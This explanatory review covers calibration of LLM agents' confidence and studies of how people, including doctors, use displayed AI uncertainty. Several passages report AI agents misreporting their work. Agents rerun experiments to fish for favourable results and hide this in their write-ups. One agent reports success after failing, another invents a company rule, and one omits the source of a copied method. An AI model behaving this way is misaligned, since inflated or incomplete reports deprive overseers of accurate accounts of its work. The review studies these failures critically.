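The agent fails one task in three, although it is nearly always right at each step. To finish 95% of tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

Multiplying the reliabilities of individual steps can misjudge how often an agent completes a task, because real errors are not independent. An agent that misreads a request carries the misreading into later steps. Suppose an agent understands nine requests out of ten and gets every step right on those, but has only an 80% chance of getting each step right on the tenth. The average step is 98% reliable, and about 90% of long tasks succeed because the errors cluster in the few requests the agent misread. Multiplying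 also underestimates success because agents can repair some of their mistakes, but it overestimates success when every step works and the plan is wrong.

In both examples, an agent that reported 98% confidence at every step would be perfectly calibrated on its steps, even though one agent finishes 67% of its tasks and the other 90%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes calibration on individual steps from calibration on the trajectory, the full sequence of actions and results. An agent is calibrated on the trajectory if, among the tasks in which it states 70% confidence at a given point, 70% eventually succeed.

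Repeated checking is also less useful when the checks share errors. If four independent reviews each caught half of all mistakes, only about 6% would get past all four, but a model that reviews its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research problems, found that agents tended to commit to an approach early and treat later results as confirmation. One agent wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395.

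### Predicting success on coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each task requires a change to real software, 107 lines on average, and hidden tests check whether the change works. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished change. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

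| Model | Actual success | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the finished change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' confidence fell during the work about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop doesn't show that they were noticing trouble. A developer who stopped an agent whenever its confidence dropped would abandon good attempts almost as often as bad ones.

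Reading the finished work didn't improve the estimates either. Their AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work began and 0.51 to 0.58 afterwards, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

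Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. The share of failed tasks given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so subtracting a constant from its estimates would have worked as well. For the other two models, it lowered confidence more on bad patches, which suggests the reviewer found some real bugs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

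Some of the recorded failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, in many cases because the hidden tests require details that the instructions leave out. If the agents had done all of those tasks properly and the tests had rejected every one, their real success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the 73%, 77% and 61% that the reviewers predicted. So bad tests probably can't explain all the overconfidence, but they could explain much of it for Claude. They also lower the AUROC, since nobody can foresee an unstated requirement by reading the code.

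These models are also no longer current. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A newer agent that passed 80.3% of tasks but still predicted 73% would look slightly underconfident, even if it were no better at telling which tasks it had passed.

The feedback that coding agents get may be one cause of the overconfidence. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent in business software, where it almost always reported success, even when it had failed. The software returns an error message when a field name is misspelled, but not when the agent breaches company policy. In one case the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards must go in the fridge, then wrote working code that followed it. If training rewards code that runs and passes tests, an agent may learn to treat a task as finished once its code runs.

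### Predictions as the work goes on

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, which at first improved the AUROC, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures at the end than after the first call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

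Claude's confidence rose in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues and fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and instructions. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge the unfinished work and told it to look for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its own confidence.

### Choosing which jobs to accept

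A better prediction is useful if it leads an agent to decline work it would get wrong. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering each model nine paid contracts in a row, each for one short Python program. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined, and it learned the result of every job it accepted. A correct program earned $1 and a faulty one lost $1, so a job was worth accepting if the chance of success was above 50%. Half the jobs were within the model's ability, so accepting all or none of them would earn zero on average, while accepting only those it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

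GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. But after a run of jobs in which it could do only half, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

The gains came mostly from accepting fewer jobs, since the models barely improved at telling feasible jobs from impossible ones. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the jobs it can do and 90% of those it can't, and earns 2.5 cents per offer. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70% and 30% instead, it earns 20 cents per offer, even if it ranks the jobs exactly as before.

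The models' choices were roughly consistent with their stated probabilities, allowing for some aversion to risk, so the bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates. That is more hopeful than Cao and colleagues' finding that models don't reliably act on their confidence. The result may be partly due to the instructions, in which Barkan and colleagues stated the payoffs and told the models to treat an earlier failure as a sign of overconfidence. They also drew the jobs from tasks that every original model had solved or every one had failed, which probably made the jobs easier to tell apart than ordinary work.

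### Calibrating a whole sequence

The simplest way to estimate confidence in a whole task is to combine the estimates for its steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three methods: taking the last step's confidence, the average or the lowest. Suppose 19 steps have a confidence of 98% and one in the middle has 40%. The last step gives 98% and the average gives 95%, although the weak step alone will probably make the task fail. The lowest, 40%, is closer to the 27% obtained by multiplying the confidences of all 20 steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates confidence from the token probabilities of the entire run, because the final action alone can look certain even after an early mistake.

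Another approach is to train the agent's stated confidence against the final outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state at every step the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. GRPO already runs several attempts at each task, so the result of each attempt can serve as the label for all its steps. The main part of the reward is the RLCR reward, applied at every step, but with the success of the whole attempt replacing the correctness of an answer. As in RLCR, rewarding success removes the incentive to fail on purpose and report 0%.

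The table gives results for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out through text commands. The last column covers four versions of the reward.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |
| ECE over all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC in the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |
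| Success if the agent attempts only the more promising half of tasks | 36% | 35–36% |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The large drop in ECE is the least informative result. Failed attempts run longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belong to successful attempts, and an agent that always reported 6% confidence would have an ECE near zero. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned something. A control that rewarded only the correct format showed no clear improvement.

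The agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail. When it attempted the same task several times, training didn't detectably improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one, except early in the attempts in TextWorld, a set of text-adventure games. Training also didn't help it choose the better half of the household tasks, a choice that a developer with limited computing time might face.

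Hathidara also shows that such results can easily mislead. In recorded runs from three environments, training raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86, because an agent still working after many steps has usually failed. A useful warning has to come early, before the step count alone can predict failure.

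### When to ask for help

The reasoning behind the answering threshold also applies to asking for help. If a success earns 1 point, a failure loses L points, and asking a person deducts h points but guarantees success, the agent should ask when its chance of failing alone is above h/(1 + L). With h = 0.5, the threshold is 50% if a failure loses nothing, but 5% if it loses 9 points. An agent can therefore work alone on changes that are easy to reverse and ask before making the few that are hard to reverse.

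A better confidence estimate may make little difference to when an agent should ask for help. For example, among the tenth of early steps where the trained ALFWorld agent was most confident, 34% to 44% came from attempts that failed. With h = 0.5 and L = 1, the agent should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 25%, so on average even those attempts should go to a person. Hathidara proposes using the confidence figure to signal when to hand over work but didn't test a handover.

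KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots, has the robot ask for help when it is uncertain which action to take. A language model proposes several possible next actions and scores each one, and conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a cut-off score. The robot acts if only one action passes the cut-off and asks for help if several do. For example, if told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl the person means. For longer tasks, KnowNo calibrates the cut-off on whole sequences, using the lowest score given to a correct action in each sequence, so that the guarantee covers the whole task and not just each step. Like other conformal guarantees, it holds only if new tasks resemble the labelled examples.

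An agent can often resolve a doubt without asking a person. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents on the same tasks and found that those that read more of the code before editing, and tested more, succeeded more consistently. But these habits hardly changed with the complexity of the task, so there is no sign that agents investigated more when they had more reason for doubt.

### Overstated results in AI research

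Many of these experiments used a hidden test to determine whether the agent succeeded. In research, the agent's own report may be the first evidence anyone sees. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents based on two models to invent a new way of training language models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Their methods were compared with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen.

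GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both write-ups implied success. The agents had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the favourable results, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were.

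According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so this case isn't purely a failure of self-assessment. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A better confidence estimate wouldn't have made the model include that admission in its write-up, but a reward for honest reporting, like OpenAI's confessions, might have. Nobody asked the agents for a probability of success, so the test doesn't measure how well calibrated they were. But it shows that a person would have had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

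The problem persisted in newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and its write-up didn't mention the source.

### Learning from forecasts

Forecasting is a clearer test of a model, because its predictions can eventually be checked against events. A model forecasting the answer to a yes-or-no question about the news can't make its forecast come true by failing on purpose, so the Brier score alone is a safe reward. But accuracy collapsed when Tan and colleagues used that score alone to train models that wrote their own answers.

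*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. In one version, a reply with no readable probability received a penalty of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. An honest forecast's average penalty is never higher than that, so a model can't expect to gain by leaving out the number. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from early work of this kind at 5–10%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. The paper also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

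*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with different rewards against their untrained base model on 965 new questions. Every trained model had a lower Brier score and ECE than the base model. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUROC, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest ECE. The rewards also led to different amounts of text during training, so the evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular reward.

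Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on questions with no list of options, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. Other language models wrote about 52,000 of these questions from 248,000 news articles. The training reward was the RLCR reward plus a point for accuracy. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, and using the RLCR reward alone made the model explore too little on hard questions, which fits the weak incentive RLCR gives when success is unlikely.

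The trained 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger commercial models in both accuracy and calibration when forecasting events from May to August 2025, after the base model's release. Chandak and colleagues also found better calibration on several benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This is encouraging because calibration has carried over poorly to unfamiliar questions in other experiments.

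A forecasting agent also has to find its evidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) divides the agent's shortfall into an information gap, from failing to find what it could have found, and a reporting gap, from stating the wrong probability given what it did find. Suppose a search would reveal which half of a set of events have a 90% chance of happening and which half have a 10% chance. An agent that doesn't search and says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). One that searches but reports 70% and 30% is badly calibrated and scores 0.13, while one that searches and reports 90% and 10% scores 0.09. In this example, searching improves the score more than fixing the calibration does.

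Brier scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) adds up the squared errors over all K possible outcomes, so a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability scores 1 − 1/K. With two outcomes, that score is 0.5, whereas the yes-or-no formula gives 0.25 for the same forecast.

Past events are also an unreliable test if the model may have read about them. Chandak and colleagues gave their model only articles published at least a month before each question's resolution date, and found that training on questions that hinted at their answers made its forecasts worse. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing on questions still open during training. It also recommends comparing a trained model with an ordinary one paired with a separate program that corrects its probabilities, using the same data and computing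 budget for both.

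## Do people decide better when a model says how sure it is?

A program can apply an exact cutoff to a model's confidence, but a person may misread the number or ignore it. People who take advice from a model can follow wrong advice, which researchers call overreliance, or reject right advice, which they call underreliance. A warning that makes people more suspicious of all advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, so an experiment that counts only one of these mistakes can make a bad warning seem effective.

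A model's confidence figure helps only if it leads someone to a better decision. If a pharmacist looks up every dose anyway, a perfectly calibrated figure of 70% makes no difference to the patient. If the pharmacist skips the lookup because the model put 95% beside a wrong dose, the figure has done harm, even if 95% of the answers with that figure are right.

### Checking every answer below 80%

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and the user checks every answer with a stated confidence below 80%. The table shows three invented models, all perfectly calibrated. We assume that checking an answer always shows whether it is right.

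| Confidence the model reports | AUROC | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on everything | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 85% on 60 answers, 72.5% on 40 | 0.59 | 40 | 11 | 9 |
| 95% on 60 answers, 57.5% on 40 | 0.78 | 40 | 17 | 3 |

Checking 40 answers at random would catch eight errors on average. Using the second model's confidence to choose which answers to check catches only three more, while using the third model's catches nine more. If the first model had been right 79% of the time and reported 79% confidence, the user would have checked all 100 answers.

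Users can also make mistakes when they check answers. Suppose a user corrects half of the wrong answers they check but changes a fifth of the right ones to wrong ones. With the third model, checking still adds about four right answers. With the second, the user introduces slightly more errors than they correct, so they would do better to accept every answer.

### What people infer from the wording

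Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, each with the model's default explanation but no confidence figure, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. On multiple-choice questions, the participants' estimates were mostly too high.

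A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants gave higher estimates as the model's wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them find errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects that confidence, they kept only the responses where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. For those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

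But matching the wording didn't improve participants' own answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. The wording was also matched after the fact, so no participant spent long enough using a model with consistently reliable wording to learn that its expressions of uncertainty were worth heeding.

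Small changes in how a model words its confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 84% of answers that began "I am sure it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The published figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Still, if half of a model's "not sure" answers were right, people who relied on so few of them would reject nearly all the right ones.

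### Doubt in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether expressions of doubt improve decisions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. One group had no AI, while the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

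| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressed doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People's accuracy was nearly nine points higher when the AI expressed doubt in the first person than when it expressed none. Doubt phrased in general terms had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Neither group did better than people who had no AI.

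Kim and colleagues chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Accuracy probably rose because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra suspicion helped. The first-person group was about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests that seeing some hedges made people warier in general. Hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and hedging a wrong one raised it by 8.4. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower their accuracy by about two points.

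The experiment also gives a rough measure of how much a wrong answer harms these users' accuracy. Seeing the AI's answer with no doubt expressed raised their accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% when the AI was wrong. The loss of 31.7 points is about three times the gain of 10.6. With those figures, an answer is worth showing only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right, which is the same threshold as for a penalty of 3. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but the result shows that the right threshold depends partly on how readily people spot a mistake.

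### Bars, diagrams and highlighted words

A newer experiment found no benefit from displaying uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw a bar with one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each reasoning step, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

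Accuracy was 65.7% with no display, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the bar. These differences could all be due to chance. The displays did change behaviour, though. Compared with people who had no display, those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often (73.0% vs 67.4%), and those who saw the diagram clicked on a source for fewer questions (32% vs 56%) and searched the web less.

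Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer without outside sources. That would be useful if the uncertainty estimates were good at identifying errors. But the researchers didn't select answers for the quality of these estimates, and they balanced the questions by both correctness and amount of uncertainty. The estimates may therefore have been little help in spotting wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence against adding an arbitrary uncertainty display, but weak evidence against one that separates right answers from wrong ones well.

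### Accuracy overall and on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a study of 272 people, with a more favourable result, to advise on AI tools for doctors. It reports that showing a system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy didn't.

In the original experiment, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Predictions*) asked members of the public, not doctors, to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants had help from a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a language model. The forest was right on 80% of the cases. A second program grouped similar people together and reported how often the forest was right about each group.

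| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw either of the displays that varied from case to case made significantly better decisions than people without AI, and slightly better ones than the AI alone. But ordinary confidence scores did at least as well as accuracy on similar people, so the experiment doesn't show that developers should replace one with the other. The comparison with no AI is imperfect because the researchers recruited that group separately. The two groups did 3.5 and 2.5 points better than people who saw only the prediction. Judging by the published standard errors, the first gain is borderline statistically significant and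 the second is not significant.

The original results are less encouraging than the 2026 article, which describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues chose cases so that the AI had high confidence in half of its errors and low confidence in the other half. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing a confidence score nearly tripled the odds that people followed a high-confidence error, and seeing accuracy on similar people nearly doubled them. The difference between the two displays could be due to chance. For low-confidence errors, both displays cut the odds that people followed the AI by about 40% or more. People were using the figures, so their decisions improved only where the figures were informative.

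These participants had advantages that most chatbot users lack. They made 50 similar decisions in a row, ten of them for practice, and learned after each one whether they had been right. This gave them a chance to find out how reliable a stated confidence of 65% or 90% was.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show people which answers to doubt, and they may not act on it anyway. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but participants got only 49.8% of questions right after seeing its answers, up from 37.0% alone. If the AI was as accurate as usual, they could have scored about 26 points higher by accepting every answer. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

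### Trials with doctors

Most trials with doctors test whether access to a language model helps. To learn whether showing the model's uncertainty helps, researchers need a trial that varies how or whether it is shown.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a trial of this second kind. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with training in AI to two groups, which both assessed six written cases with a language model's advice. According to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, the control group saw the advice in its standard form. The other group first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, then a coloured confidence signal beside each recommendation, with red for low confidence.

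ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests coloured signals and an accuracy figure together, so it can't separate their effects. Its main question is whether doctors accept fewer incorrect recommendations. A full assessment would also count how often a red signal leads them to reject a correct one.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* tested the display of uncertainty with a different kind of AI, a program that draws outlines on spinal scans. Nine doctors reviewed the outlines. When they could see where the program was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. This is an improvement only if the doctors still noticed the bad outlines, which trust ratings and review times don't measure.

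Trials of general assistance show why doctors might need a good signal of how sure a model is. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, randomly gave doctors either error-free advice or advice containing deliberate errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Those given the flawed advice still scored significantly lower.

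Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a large average benefit from a model that cites medical sources. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin conditions, then saw the model's answer and sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no group that looked at each question twice without the model's help, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

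The citations worked much like a confidence signal. The model answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the doctors who rated its sources found at least one that supported its answer, and 65.8% otherwise. The next table shows what doctors did when either their first answer or the model's advice was right, but not both.

| Situation | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
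| Doctor wrong, model right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A signal that is usually reliable can therefore reduce one error while increasing the other. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. A high confidence figure on a wrong answer could plausibly have a similar effect, though Chanda and colleagues didn't test displayed probabilities.

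The form of a model's explanation also affects people's decisions. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment in which radiologists did best when the model reasoned step by step, and were more likely to follow wrong advice when it listed several possible diagnoses. Puri and colleagues' method also gives several diagnoses, each with a probability, which is a reason to test it with doctors as well as on benchmarks.

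Doctors may still be better able than the public to use a warning, because they can more often replace a doubtful answer with a good one. In an experiment on skin conditions reported by Digital Health Insights, explanations often made people more confident in wrong answers, but trained clinicians were much harder to persuade.

### The costs of warnings and refusals

Warnings slow people down. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 23 seconds longer on an answer with a general expression of doubt than on one without. At that rate, the 40 warnings in the earlier example of a model with an AUROC of 0.59 would add about 15 minutes, and 29 of them would be about right answers. People might learn to ignore warnings that are usually false alarms, but the experiment gave each person only eight questions, too few to show whether they do.

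Withholding a right answer does more harm than giving it with a warning, because the user never sees the answer. If the same model withheld those 40 answers, its users would lose 29 right answers to avoid 11 wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.78, they would lose 23 right answers to avoid 17 wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) attributes such losses to confidence that is well calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones poorly.

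Expressing doubt can also put people off. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants' willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5 when it expressed doubt in the first person, and one participant called the system "very non-committal". General expressions of doubt didn't have this effect, but they also improved decisions less. Some loss of trust was appropriate because the system was wrong half the time, but a similar loss of trust in a more accurate system could drive users back to worse sources or to a competing model that sounds surer.

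Conversely, a precise number can reassure people when it shouldn't. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models reported the same numerical confidence for patients from unfamiliar settings as for textbook cases. A doctor who reads 92% can't tell which kind of case it refers to. Agreement with a model can also be falsely reassuring. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee described "a false sense of security" when the AI's suggestion matched their own idea.

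### From training to patients

None of the studies cited here measured how uncertainty training affects real outcomes. In the experiments with language models and the public, the expressions of confidence came from prompts, token probabilities or phrases that the researchers added. None of these experiments used a model trained with a calibration reward such as RLCR, so they don't show whether better training would lead to better decisions.

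Medical studies that train models usually end before a doctor sees the model's output. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* fine-tuned models to recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain and tested them on hospital records. The best score for recognising uncertainty was 0.057 among untrained models and 0.658 among trained ones. These scores measure agreement with labels, so they don't show what a doctor would do after seeing the warning.

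The evidence about patients is weak even for AI assistance in general. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of the evidence as low for improvements in diagnosis and very low for decisions about referrals and tests. A confidence figure would have to improve those referral and testing decisions, since a doctor who doubts a diagnosis usually orders a test or asks a specialist.
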